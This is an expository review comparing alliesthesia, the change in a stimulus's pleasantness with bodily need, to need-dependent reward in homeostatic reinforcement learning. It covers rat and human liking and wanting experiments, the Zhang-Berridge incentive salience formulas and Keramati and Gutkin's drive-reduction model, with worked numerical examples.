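# Need-dependent reward in homeostatic reinforcement learning compared with need-dependent pleasure (alliesthesia)

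## Background: pleasure, motivation and reward

A sweet drink tastes good to a person who has not eaten since the day before. After a large meal, the same person may find the same drink unpleasant, although it still tastes sweet. In 1971 the physiologist Michel Cabanac named this alliesthesia, from Greek words for "changed" and "sensation". Alliesthesia is the change in how pleasant the same stimulus is as the body's internal state changes. It is positive when the stimulus becomes more pleasant and negative when it becomes less pleasant.

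Negative alliesthesia is easy to produce. In *Diet induced weight loss accelerates onset of negative alliesthesia in obese women*, Frankham, Gosselin and Cabanac (2005) gave ten women who had fasted overnight a caramel or a sip of a vanilla drink every three minutes. All ten rated the taste as pleasant at first. Before the diet, their ratings took about 22 minutes on average to fall to indifference, and the median participant stopped after 33 minutes because the taste had become unpleasant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may enjoy a taste less, or not at all, while its quality and intensity stay much the same.

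In *Alliesthesia. Up-date of the Word and Concept*, Cabanac (2020) later broadened the term to cover changes of pleasure in any mental process, including grammar and politics. This definition loses the link with bodily need, so the older sense is more useful for a comparison with artificial agents.

Reinforcement learning agents can now have something that looks similar to need-dependent pleasure. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent keeps track of internal variables such as energy or water, and the reward it gets from a drink depends on how much water it lacks. More commonly, the designer gives the agent the same reward for every drink. Whether an agent with need-dependent reward is more like a creature that likes things than an agent with fixed reward depends on what liking is, and on which of several quantities inside the agent we compare it with.

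### Homeostasis and the set point

Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its internal conditions within the bounds it needs to survive. Each condition is called an internal variable, and its best level is its set point. A deficit is how far the variable lies below its set point.

How pleasant a stimulus is depends on the set point as well as on the current value of the regulated variable. The 2014 paper *The Response of Human Thermal Sensation and Its Prediction to Temperature Step-Change* gives the example of a person with a body temperature of 37.5 °C. At the usual set point of 37 °C, this person is slightly too hot, and warmth on the skin is unpleasant. If a fever has raised the set point to 38 °C, the person is half a degree too cold, and the same warmth is pleasant.

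Cabanac (1979), in *Sensory pleasure*, generalized from such cases that pleasure indicates a useful stimulus and displeasure a dangerous one, and that the brain judges both against the set point. This rule may be too simple, since biologists disagree about which variables have a set point. Frankham and colleagues defend one for body weight, while critics argue for a "settling point", a level at which weight comes to rest without any target. In an artificial agent, the set point is not in dispute because the designer programs it.

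### Liking and wanting

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists explained motivation by drives. A drive was an unpleasant state, such as hunger, that goaded the animal into action, and reward consisted in getting rid of it. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recounts how experiments with brain electrodes in the 1960s upset this picture. Electrical stimulation at certain sites made rats start to eat or drink, as if it had increased their drive, and yet the rats worked eagerly to switch the same current on. If reward were the removal of a drive, they should have avoided it. Psychologists moved to theories of incentive, in which hunger acts mainly by making food more attractive. (In homeostatic reinforcement learning "drive" has a thinner meaning: a single number for how far all the internal variables together lie from their set points.)

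Berridge divided the attraction of food into liking and wanting. Liking is the hedonic response to a stimulus when the animal receives it. Wanting, also called incentive salience, is the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue that predicts it. The two usually occur together, and until the late 1980s Berridge and colleagues thought they were the same thing.

Rats cannot report how much they like a taste, so the taste reactivity test infers it from their facial and body movements. Sweet tastes make human infants lick their lips and move their tongues rhythmically, and bitter tastes make them gape and shake their heads. Rats make several of the same movements. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, ran one millilitre of weak sugar water through an implanted tube into each rat's mouth over one minute, filmed the animal, and scored the video frame by frame.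 They counted tongue protrusions and paw licks as liking, and gapes, head shakes and chin rubs as disgust. Because the liquid goes straight into the mouth, the rat does not have to seek it or work for it, so the test measures liking separately from wanting.

The method works only for tastes, and only in animals with mobile faces. Anselme and Robinson (2015), in *"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness*, point out that it can't be used on insects because their heads are expressionless. It doesn't work for robots either, because a designer can program a robot's face to show any expression.

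Researchers have used this test to find small patches of brain tissue, called hedonic hotspots, that amplify liking. In a rat, each is about a cubic millimetre. They respond to opioids (the family of chemicals that includes morphine and the brain's own endorphins) and to a few other signals but, according to Berridge, never to dopamine. Murata and Berridge found a new hotspot in the olfactory tubercle, a region at the base of the forebrain. An opioid drug injected into its inner front part raised liking reactions to 173% of the control level, while the same drug in the outer front part cut them to 61%. The drug did not trigger the movements before the sugar arrived, so it strengthened the response to the taste rather than just moving the face muscles.

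How much an animal eats is a poor guide to how much it likes the food. The review *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes how researchers mapped the effects of the same drug in part of the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain. The drug tripled liking reactions at only one hotspot, but it increased food intake between two and eight times wherever they injected it in that part, including places where it reduced liking.

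The more an animal wants a reward, the more readily it approaches it, the harder it works for it, and the greater the obstacles it will cross to reach it. Dopamine is the main chemical involved in wanting. When Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the animals lost all interest in eating, but their facial reactions to sweetness stayed normal. Similarly, drugs that block dopamine in people lower their reports of wanting more food or cocaine but don't change their ratings of the pleasure.

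Animals can also strongly want something unpleasant. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, stimulated certain neurons in the amygdala of rats with laser light whenever the animals came near a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Rats in which the light acted on neurons with one type of dopamine receptor took about 14 shocks a session, against fewer than two for control rats. They climbed over a barrier about ten times in twenty minutes to reach the rod and be shocked again. The appeal of the laser itself does not seem to explain this, because some of these rats would not work for the laser alone, yet the rod attracted them almost as strongly as it did the others. When the experimenters switched the laser off, contacts fell below 15% of their earlier level, so the rats had not acquired a lasting taste for shocks.

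*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, accepts that dopamine can alter wanting without altering liking, but ties most such cases to artificial interference or to disorders such as addiction. On this view, wanting normally works through reward value, so the distinction between wanting and liking matters little in ordinary life. This is a fair warning about healthy animals, but the distinction still matters for a comparison with machines, because an engineer may well build a counterpart of one and leave out the other.

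### Why liking need not be conscious

Berridge puts the technical terms "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish them from the conscious feelings that the everyday words describe. "Liking" is a response that an observer can detect, whether or not the animal feels it.

The best-known evidence that such a separation is possible comes from an experiment on people. Psychologists showed thirsty volunteers happy or angry faces, too briefly to be noticed, and then offered them a fruit drink. After happy faces the volunteers poured more, drank more and would pay more for the drink; after angry faces they did the opposite. Their ratings of their own mood did not change, so something positive or negative had happened in them that they could not report. However, pouring and paying are closer to wanting than to liking, so the experiment supports unconscious liking only indirectly. Anselme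 and Robinson, who favour the idea of unconscious "liking", concede that nobody has yet demonstrated a full double dissociation between the unconscious processes and their conscious counterparts.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux rejects this usage. He holds that an emotion is always a conscious feeling, and that the way to find out whether someone has one is to ask them. Berridge answers that people often misreport the causes of their own reactions, and that a computer program may talk convincingly about enjoying a sunset without enjoying anything. If a machine's words are weak evidence of feeling, a number labelled "pleasure" in its code is even weaker evidence. The practical merit of the technical definition is that it lets researchers compare a rat's liking with a process in a machine before anyone has settled whether either involves feeling.

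### Reward, value and prediction error

In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each moment the agent is in some state, meaning the parts of its situation that affect what happens next. It chooses an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, which in this field is only a number. The agent's task is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time.

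An action that earns nothing now may pay off much later, so the agent needs an estimate of what lies ahead. This estimate is the value. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of taking an action in a state as the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there, takes that action and then keeps to its policy. Designers often discount later rewards: they multiply a reward *k* steps away by γ<sup>*k*</sup>, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state *s* is then

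*V*(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + γ × (the average value of the states that may come next),

where *r*(*s*) is the reward in that state.

The agent does not know these values at first. It learns them from its mistakes. After each step from a state *s* to a state *s′* it computes a prediction error,

δ = *r*(*s*) + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*),

which is positive when things have turned out better than expected and negative when they have turned out worse. It then adds a small fraction of δ to its old estimate of *V*(*s*).

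A small example from Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, shows how far apart these quantities can lie. An animal begins in a starting state. With a probability of 0.3 it finds a morsel of food, and ten steps after the start its gut reports the nourishment, which counts as a reward of 1. With a probability of 0.7 it finds nothing and the episode ends. The reward in the starting state is 0. Its value, without discounting, is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. (With γ = 0.9 it would be only about 0.1, because the reward is ten steps away.)

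Once the animal has learned these values, finding the morsel produces a prediction error of 1 − 0.3 = +0.7, though no reward has arrived yet. Finding nothing produces an error of −0.3. When the gut delivers the reward of 1, the prediction error is 0 because the animal fully expected it.

The word "reward" doesn't settle which of these numbers should be compared with pleasure, because its meaning varies. Berridge uses it to cover liking, wanting and learning together, whereas in reinforcement learning it is one input to a calculation. There is no simple match in the brain either. Dayan cites substantial evidence that short bursts of activity in some dopamine neurons track the prediction error, but dopamine underlies wanting, not liking.

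In homeostatic reinforcement learning, as Dayan summarises it, a move towards the set point brings positive reward and a move away from it brings negative reward, so need enters the reward itself. But need can also affect an agent whose reward is fixed. Suppose a delivery robot earns one point for each parcel and can sense its battery level. It will learn to value the charging station more when the battery is low, because it can't deliver parcels with an empty battery, but each parcel still earns one point. To an observer, charging would seem to have become more attractive to the robot.

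### Three questions for every case

Behaviour that changes with need is therefore not enough to show that a process resembles alliesthesia. Three questions help to distinguish the cases, and they apply to rats, simulated agents and robots.

1. Which quantity changes with need? It may be the reward, the value, the prediction error or merely the choice of action. In alliesthesia it is the pleasantness of the stimulus.
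2. Does the change arise on receipt of the stimulus or in anticipation of it? Liking is a response to the sugar on the tongue. A value that rises at the sight of a charging station is closer to wanting.
3. What does the quantity do inside the system? In many artificial agents the reward adjusts the estimates during training and plays no part in what the agent does afterwards. For the women who ate caramels every three minutes, the displeasure of the latest one was the reason to stop.

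## How need changes liking and wanting in people and rats

### The same sugar, swallowed or spat out

Cabanac's early experiments held the stimulus constant and changed the state of the body. In one, people with empty stomachs repeatedly tasted a 25% glucose solution and rated how pleasant each sample was. Their ratings fell from pleasant to unpleasant over the session if they swallowed the samples, but stayed pleasant if they spat them out. Because the solution was equally sweet in both cases, the change depended on sugar reaching the stomach and gut, not on people tiring of the taste.

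Long-term dieting prevented this fall in the pleasantness of sugar. This fits the idea of a set point for body weight, because a person below that weight still needs sugar after drinking some. But Frankham and colleagues found that after obese women lost weight on a diet, caramels became unpleasant to them sooner than before. A set point can explain both results only if some diets lower it, and that explanation is hard to refute without an independent way to measure the set point.

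Cabanac ran a similar experiment with temperature. People sat in a bath that made the whole body too hot or too cold and dipped one hand into water of a different temperature. *What Is Sensation?* (Cabanac, 1992) reports that people whose core was too cold found moderate warmth pleasant and cold unpleasant, while overheated people found the opposite. Core temperature predicted how pleasant the water would feel. The pleasure lasted only until the body returned to its normal temperature, after which warmth and coolness both felt nearly neutral.

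In 1971 Cabanac used results like these to argue that pleasure signals usefulness. If he is right, people can do what their bodies need without knowing any physiology, by seeking what is pleasant and avoiding what is unpleasant. Temperature experiments gave this some support. When researchers told people to choose the most pleasant skin temperature, the equations that predicted their choices from their body temperatures were practically the same as the equations for shivering and sweating.

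In this account, pleasure indicates that a stimulus is useful and moves the person towards it. Berridge later assigned these functions to two different processes, liking and wanting, and Cabanac's experiments can't show whether need affects one or both. The link between pleasure and usefulness also has exceptions. Anselme and Robinson point out that animals drink more of a saccharin solution than of water, although saccharin has no nutritional value, so sweetness is at best an imperfect sign of nourishment. Feeding an animal or a person through a vein does little to reduce appetite.

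### Taste reactivity in hungry and sodium-depleted rats

Berridge used the taste reactivity test in 1991 to find out whether hunger changes liking in rats. Rats made more liking reactions to sweet tastes after 48 hours without food, and fewer after a large intake of calories. Their disgust reactions did not change in either case, so a full rat liked sugar less but did not find it disgusting.

Another experiment from the same year, reported in *Facial consummatory responses in rats support the ponderostat hypothesis* (1991), found a full reversal. (The "ponderostat" is the supposed regulator of body weight.) The researchers put a drop of strong sugar syrup into each rat's mouth every five minutes for an hour, and at the start of the hour they injected about a gram of glucose directly into the stomach. Before the injection the rats responded to the syrup with the usual movements of eating,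 and afterwards they responded with movements of aversion. This experiment complements Cabanac's comparison of swallowing with spitting, because the injected glucose reached the stomach without being tasted, whereas the sugar spat out in Cabanac's experiment was tasted but never reached the stomach.

The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether satiety can turn a sweet taste from good to bad in rats, and other results make the effect of hunger look even less regular. Grill and colleagues found that hunger increased rats' mouth movements only after glucose had stopped flowing into the mouth, not during the flow. *Taste reactivity in satiated, ready to eat and starved rats* reports that the longer rats had gone without food, up to most of a day, the more persistently they kept turning towards the source of an attractive taste. Longer deprivation did not necessarily make them harder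 to distract while they were tasting it. The paper warns that claims about hunger and taste have to specify whether the taste is on the tongue or only expected. This is again the difference between liking and wanting, and hunger seems to affect responses to the expected taste more reliably.

Salt gives a much clearer result. Rats normally react to very salty water with disgust, but Berridge and colleagues showed in 1984 that rats short of sodium respond to it as if it were pleasant. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) squirted a 9% salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, into the mouths of sodium-depleted rats. Liking reactions were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and disgust reactions fell by more than half. With overnight access to a 3% solution, depleted rats drank 20.7 ml, compared with 2.7 ml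 in their normal state.

Sodium depletion also changes how dopamine neurons respond to salt. The 2019 paper *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes recordings of these neurons in rats licking a salty solution. When the rats had normal sodium levels, they licked less and the neurons' activity fell below its resting level. After depletion, the rats licked vigorously and the neurons responded more strongly than they had to sugar. If dopamine serves wanting rather than liking, as Berridge argues, then sodium depletion changed both wanting and liking.

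According to the same paper, salt is the only known food that can be a punishment or a reward depending on the body's state. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* notes that most foods remain attractive to an animal that needs nothing, though eating too much of them can cause discomfort. Salt may be less of an exception in ratings of pleasantness than in behaviour, because the glucose that Cabanac's volunteers swallowed also went from pleasant to unpleasant.

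### A day without food

In people, researchers can ask about pleasure and measure effort in the same experiment. For *Fasting for 24 Hours Heightens Reward from Food and Food-Related Cues* (2014), Cameron, Goldfield and colleagues tested nine men and six women twice, once after breakfast and once after about 24 hours without food. The participants ate a little of their favourite snack and fruit and marked how palatable each was on a 150-millimetre line. The average mark for the snack was 120.5 mm after breakfast and 135.1 mm after the fast, and for the fruit it was 112.3 mm and 130.9 mm. Across all the foods they ate that day, including pizza and a dessert, ratings were 15% higher after the fast.

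A computer task measured wanting. Participants pressed a button to earn points, each worth a gram of either the snack or the fruit. The number of presses needed per point rose over five rounds, from 4 to 64 for the snack but only from 4 to 12 for the fruit. After the fast, people pressed 614 times for the snack instead of 382, an increase of 61%. Their presses for the fruit fell from 202 to 145, a drop of 28%.

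So fasting made the fruit taste better but made people work less for it. The task offered both foods at once, however, so working for crisps left less time to work for grapes. The result shows that hunger increased the appeal of the snack more than that of the fruit, not that hungry people want fruit less when there is nothing else to eat. Even so, anyone who used button presses to measure liking would have concluded that the fruit had become less pleasant, when its rating had risen by 17%.

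We also can't conclude from the 61% and the 15% that need acts four times as strongly on wanting as on liking. The snack's palatability was already rated 120 mm out of a possible 150 before the fast, so it had little room to rise, while the number of presses had far more. Fasting also raised the amount participants ate at a free dessert buffet from 491 to 855 kilocalories, but the increase in their presses for the snack did not predict how much more they ate.

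Participants also looked at photographs of food and rated how pleasant it would taste "right now". Cameron and colleagues distinguish these forecasts from ratings of food that people have just eaten. On the day with breakfast, a pizza lunch lowered the ratings for both sweet and savoury foods. On the day of the fast, it lowered them only for savoury foods. Hunger may explain why the ratings for sweet foods did not fall, but so may sensory-specific satiety, the tendency to lose interest in a flavour just eaten faster than in other flavours. This effect can occur whether or not people still need food.

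### Wanting salt before tasting it in the new state

Need could change wanting simply because it changes liking. A hungry animal enjoys its food more, remembers this, and goes after the food more eagerly the next time it is hungry. To test whether need can change wanting directly, an experimenter has to put an animal into a state of need it has never been in and see what it does before it tastes anything.

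The psychologist Frederick Toates proposed in the 1980s that need acts directly, so that a cue's pull depends on the animal's state when it meets the cue. Dalbir Bindra's earlier theory held that a cue that regularly precedes food takes on some of the food's attraction, which implies that the cue should still attract an animal that has just eaten its fill. Berridge compares Toates's proposal with alliesthesia, since hunger makes the smell of a roast more attractive much as it makes the roast more pleasant.

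Salt suits a test because laboratory rats get plenty of it in their food and have never been short of sodium. Robinson and Berridge trained twelve rats with three metal levers that slid out of the walls of a chamber, two of them accompanied by distinctive sounds. A pulse of the 9% salt solution flowed into the rat's mouth after one lever appeared, and sugar water flowed in after another. Nothing followed the third. The liquids arrived whether or not the rats pressed anything. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away when the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

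After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together produce the brain signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers again without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any day of training. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever had come out. The sugar lever was no more attractive than before, and the rats still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the depletion had not merely made them more active.

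The rats had only ever found this salt disgusting, and they had not tasted it since the injections, so they could not have been pursuing a remembered pleasure. Their need for sodium, combined with their knowledge that the lever predicted salt, made the repulsive lever attractive. In the second half of the session the salt solution followed the lever again, and the rats now liked it, but the lever did not become more attractive. When their sodium levels had recovered a few days later, the lever lost much of its attraction, again without another taste of the strong solution.

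One possible weakness is that the rats had already learned from the sugar that a lever could be worth approaching. Robinson and Berridge accept that this may have contributed to the result. It can't be the whole explanation, because the third lever did not become more attractive.

A more serious complication is that more than 80% of the rats made liking reactions to the salt lever itself near the end of its presentation, when the salt would normally have arrived. Robinson and Berridge call this conditioned alliesthesia. The reactions were only about a sixth as frequent as those to the salt solution later in the day, and they came after the approach had begun. Even so, they mean that need changed both the wanting of a cue and some anticipatory form of liking before the rats had any experience of liking the salt itself, so the experiment does not show wanting without liking.

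The brain measurements leave the same ambiguity. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge counted neurons containing Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity. The combination of the salt lever and sodium depletion increased Fos most, by 1,700%, in a part of the nucleus accumbens that contains one of the hedonic hotspots. It also at least tripled Fos in several other regions, including the one where many dopamine neurons originate. Depletion without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer places. The brain therefore responded to the combination of cue and need, but the response included areas involved in both wanting and liking.

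### A formula for need-dependent wanting

Four years earlier, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) proposed a mathematical model that covers this kind of result in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. It starts from the value that an animal learns in ordinary reinforcement learning. If wanting were the same as this value, the salt lever would remain repulsive until the rat had tasted salt in its new state and corrected its estimate.

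Zhang and colleagues therefore add a factor κ (kappa) for the current state of the body. It applies at the moment the animal meets the cue and leaves the stored value untouched. When the body is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and wanting equals the learned value. An appetite raises κ above 1 and satiety lowers it towards 0, but it is always positive. For a state *s* with reward *r*(*s*), followed by a state *s′*, the pull of the cue is either

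*W*(*s*) = κ × *r*(*s*) + γ*V*(*s′*)

or

*W*(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + log κ + γ*V*(*s′*).

The first form multiplies the reward by the need factor, and the second adds the logarithm of the need factor to it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sweet taste whose learned value is +1.3 and a salty one whose learned value is −1.3, and let κ vary between 0.1 and 5. With natural logarithms, and with nothing further to come after the reward, the results are:

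| Need factor κ | Sweet, multiplied | Sweet, added | Salt, multiplied | Salt, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 | 2.9 | −6.5 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −1.0 | −0.13 | −3.6 |

Multiplying a negative value by a positive κ always gives a negative value. If the rat's need for sodium multiplies the value of the salt lever by 5, the lever becomes five times as repulsive, which is the opposite of what happened. A very small κ brings the value close to zero but never above it. Adding log κ can change the value's sign. In this example, salt becomes attractive once log κ exceeds 1.3, or κ exceeds about 3.7. Addition can also make a pleasant taste unpleasant. With κ at 0.1, the sweet taste falls to −1.0, like the drinks that Cabanac's volunteers no longer enjoyed, whereas multiplication would leave it faintly pleasant however full the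 volunteers were.

A multiplicative model can still reverse the value if its need factor can be negative. *Neural Networks With Motivation* does this in its simplest example. Salt has a positive magnitude, and the motivation for salt is normally −1 but rises to +1 when the animal lacks sodium, so their product changes from negative to positive.

Zhang and colleagues reject this approach because it reverses the order of preferences. Suppose three salt solutions have values of −0.5, −1 and −2. Multiplying them by −1 makes the worst solution the best. Adding 1.6 gives 1.1, 0.6 and −0.4, so the mildest remains the best. They argue that the second pattern is closer to real reversals, in which an animal's favorite food often remains the least unpleasant after the whole group has become unpleasant. This is convincing for sweet foods after an illness but less obviously right for salt, since the strongest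 solution contains the most sodium and a badly depleted animal might well come to prefer it. Testing several concentrations before and after depletion would help to decide between the models.

A larger weakness is that the model contains both formulas. Zhang and colleagues use multiplication when a reward only becomes stronger or weaker and addition when it changes sign, so the modeller has to know the outcome before choosing the formula. They also give no rule for calculating κ from the amount of sodium the body lacks. They describe the model as a step towards a better one. The model does show that wanting can change at once while the learned value stays the same.

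Researchers tested the model on salt by recording from neurons in the ventral pallidum, a brain region that relays reward signals that influence action. During training, a tone that predicted sugar made the neurons fire strongly, and a tone that predicted intense salt did not. In rats newly depleted of sodium, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone, even before the rats had tasted salt again. These recordings can't be used to tell which formula is right, because a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero. It may rise from almost nothing to a high rate whether or not the underlying value has changed sign.

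Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment did not separate wanting from liking, because a sodium deficit increases both. To separate them, they turned to amphetamine, a drug that stimulates dopamine. Their rats learned that a first cue led to a second cue, and the second cue to sugar. With a sugar reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the second cue has a value of 1 and the first a value of 0.9. If amphetamine doubles κ, the multiplicative formula raises the second cue's value to 2 but leaves the first at 0.9, because no reward directly follows the first cue. The neurons changed in the predicted direction. They normally responded most to the first cue, but their response shifted towards the second under amphetamine or in rats sensitised by earlier doses. Liking for the sugar did not increase, so a drug can raise wanting alone.

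### When a rat has to taste first

Other experiments seem to contradict the one with the salt lever. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for sugar water, then gave them an aversion to it by pairing its taste with illness. Rats that had not tasted the sugar water again kept pressing "as though they were ignorant of their aversion", as Dickinson and Balleine write in a passage quoted by Zhang and colleagues. Rats that had tasted it again hardly pressed. Dickinson and Balleine use the term incentive learning for the way an animal discovers what a food is now worth through its own reaction to it.

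The same thing happens with salt. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies in which rats experiencing a salt appetite for the first time did not perform actions that had previously produced salt until they had tasted salt in that state.

Dickinson and Balleine's rats had learned that an action produces a result. To decide whether the action was worthwhile, they could rely only on an outdated memory of how good the result was. Robinson and Berridge's salt lever was a cue, and pressing it had never produced anything. The rats had to remember only that the lever went with a salty taste, and their current need made anything associated with that taste attractive. A need can therefore change an animal's response to a cue immediately but leave its plans unchanged until it has tasted the food.

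The boundary between the two is not perfectly sharp. In some older experiments, sodium depletion immediately made rats press a lever they had previously pressed for salt. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the rats may have pressed it because it attracted them, since such a lever is a cue for salt as well as a tool for getting it.

If Dickinson and Balleine are right, these animals update a food's value when they taste it in the new state and find it pleasant or unpleasant, and their later decisions depend on that value. Need would then affect goal-directed action through liking, but affect the pull of a cue directly. Alliesthesia would therefore play a role in learning as well as making a meal enjoyable.

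The need to taste first may be specific to rats rather than a requirement of planning. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan have proposed a planning agent that calculates the new value of a goal before experiencing it. Zhang and colleagues concede that such an agent might approach the salt lever at once. A learner that had stored a single value for the lever would avoid it, and so would a homeostatic agent unless it could recalculate the lever's value from its current deficit.

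However, two features of the animals' behaviour do not look like planning. The rats nibbled the lever, which would be of no use to an agent that only treated the lever as a sign of salt. A cue's effect is also brief. In experiments with amphetamine, a sugar cue lasting about 30 seconds set off a burst of lever pressing that died away when the cue ended, even though the drug was still active. A planner that had worked out that sugar was now worth more should have kept pressing.

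### Is alliesthesia a hallmark of liking?

Need changes the pleasantness of a taste, but the sodium-depleted rats give us a strong reason not to treat dependence on need as a hallmark of liking. Their need changed how they approached a lever, how much they drank, how their dopamine neurons fired and how their faces responded to salt. Zhang and colleagues even suggest that need may affect wanting more strongly than liking. If we knew only that the rats' interest in salt had grown with their deficit, we could not tell whether wanting or liking had changed. Their reaction to salt on the tongue points to liking, and sugar produces that reaction even in well-fed rats.

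The link with need is also looser than Cabanac's experiments suggested. *Effect of time-of-day on human dynamic thermal perception* (Vellei, Pigliautile and Pisello, 2023) cites several experiments in which people with a normal core temperature found heating or cooling pleasant. It was enough that their skin as a whole was somewhat warmer or cooler than its neutral level, and that heating or cooling one part of the body relieved this. If pleasure depended on how far the core of the body is from its set point, these people should have been indifferent to warmth and coolness.

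One experiment shows how quickly thermal pleasure can come and go. Fourteen people sat in a room at about 27 °C, which is close to neutral for someone lightly dressed, while a fan behind them repeatedly cooled their necks and then stopped. Every minute, they rated their pleasure on a scale from −3 to +3. Among the eight people who took part in the afternoon, the average rating over the last two cycles was −0.38 at the end of the cooling and +1.12 at the first rating after the fan stopped. By the last rating of the rewarming period, it had dropped to +0.44. Average skin temperature had meanwhile risen from 32.4 °C to 32.7 °C, with only 0.1 °C of that rise coming before the peak in pleasure. Over the whole experiment, warming brought a surge of pleasure only when people had felt cool beforehand.

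The group was small and its ratings varied widely. Vellei and colleagues measured skin temperature at 16 places but did not measure core temperature, so the evidence that pleasure can arise without any deviation in core temperature comes from the earlier experiments they cite. They also found that the timing of the pleasure followed the relief from feeling cool more closely than it followed skin temperature.

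One way to defend Cabanac's principle is to treat skin temperature as another internal variable with its own set point. The other is to say that skin temperature predicts changes in core temperature, so warmth on cool skin is useful before any deficit develops. Both are reasonable, since a body that waited for its core to cool before seeking warmth would act late. But both make it harder to say in advance which deficit a given pleasure depends on. If a designer makes core temperature an agent's only thermal variable and rewards the agent only for correcting deviations in it, warming the agent's cool skin will bring no reward while its core stays at the set point.

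## Reward as the reduction of need: Keramati and Gutkin's model

The standard version of such an agent comes from the theoretical neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, who intended it as a theory of animals rather than a design for machines. They started from the psychologist Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory of reward, which dominated the study of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, Keramati and Gutkin (2011) expressed this theory as a formula and used it to calculate a reinforcement learning agent's reward.

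The combination explains both what makes an outcome rewarding and how an animal learns to obtain it. Reinforcement learning explains the learning but takes the rewards as given. Models of homeostasis explain why a cold animal should warm itself, but not how it discovers that pressing a lever switches on a heater.

The model also answers some old objections to Hull. Money and dinner bells motivate people although they reduce no bodily need. Reinforcement learning explains this, because cues that predict a meal acquire some of its value. Animals also eat, drink and shiver before they have any deficit, and an agent that looks ahead may do the same. Food delivered straight into a vein is a poor reward even though it reduces the need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) explain this in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* by also assuming that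 animals estimate nourishment from taste. The electrode experiments that turned psychologists away from Hull remain a problem for the model, because a current that increases drive should be a punishment in it too.

### Drive and reward

The agent's internal state *H* is a list of levels *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and so on, one for each internal variable. Each level has a set point, *h*<sub>1</sub>\*, *h*<sub>2</sub>\* and so on. The drive is

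*d*(*H*) = (∑<sub>*i*</sub> |*h*<sub>*i*</sub>\* − *h*<sub>*i*</sub>|<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>1/*m*</sup>, with *n* > *m* > 1.

To calculate it, take the distance of each variable from its set point, raise it to the power *n*, add up the results and take the *m*-th root of the sum. An outcome such as a meal changes the levels by an amount *K*, and its reward is the drive before the outcome minus the drive after it:

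*r*(*H*, *K*) = *d*(*H*) − *d*(*H* + *K*).

Suppose that energy is the only internal variable, its set point is 10, *n* is 4 and *m* is 2. The drive is then the square of the distance from the set point. A meal adds 2 units of energy. At level 4, the agent is 6 units short and its drive is 36. The meal takes it to level 6, where the drive is 16, so the reward is 20. At level 8, the same meal reduces the drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4. At level 9, it moves the agent from one unit below the set point to one unit above, which leaves the drive unchanged and gives no reward. At level 10, the meal raises the drive from 0 to 4, for a reward of −4.

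If the agent starts at level 4 and keeps eating, its successive meals give rewards of 20, 12, 4 and −4. This pattern looks much like the ratings of the women who ate a caramel every three minutes. The model also matches Cabanac's comparison of swallowing with spitting, because the reward of the next meal falls only if the last one changed the internal state.

The model fits alliesthesia less well once the animal is full. In the model, any food that takes an animal past its set point is a punishment. In Berridge's experiment, rats that had taken in many calories liked sugar less but showed no more disgust at it than before.

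In this model, an unmet need also lowers the reward for reducing a different need. Suppose the agent at level 4 is also 6 units short of water, and the meal contains no water. Its drive is √(6<sup>4</sup> + 6<sup>4</sup>), or about 50.9, before the meal and √(4<sup>4</sup> + 6<sup>4</sup>), or about 39.4, after it. The meal's reward is now about 11.5 instead of 20. The table gives the meal's reward at several energy levels, and the last column gives the reward if the drive is simply the distance from the set point.

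| Energy level before the meal | Energy the only need | Water also 6 units short | Energy the only need, drive = plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 11.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −4 | −0.2 | −2 |

The exponents can be confusing in the original papers. The 2011 paper gives the condition as *m* > *n* > 2, which must be a mistake. With *n* = 2 and *m* = 4, the meal would be worth 0.45 at level 4 and 1.41 at level 8, so hunger would make food less rewarding. Some later papers use *m* for the power instead of the root.

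### Why the drive has to be curved

If the drive is plain distance from the set point, the meal is worth 2 to an agent at level 4 and to one at level 8. The agent still loses interest near the set point, and overeating still counts as a punishment, but a starving agent gets no more from a meal than a slightly hungry one. In people and rats, need changes pleasantness by degrees. With a single need, defining reward as the reduction of need produces this effect only if the drive is curved so that each unit of deficit counts for more the further the agent is from its set point.

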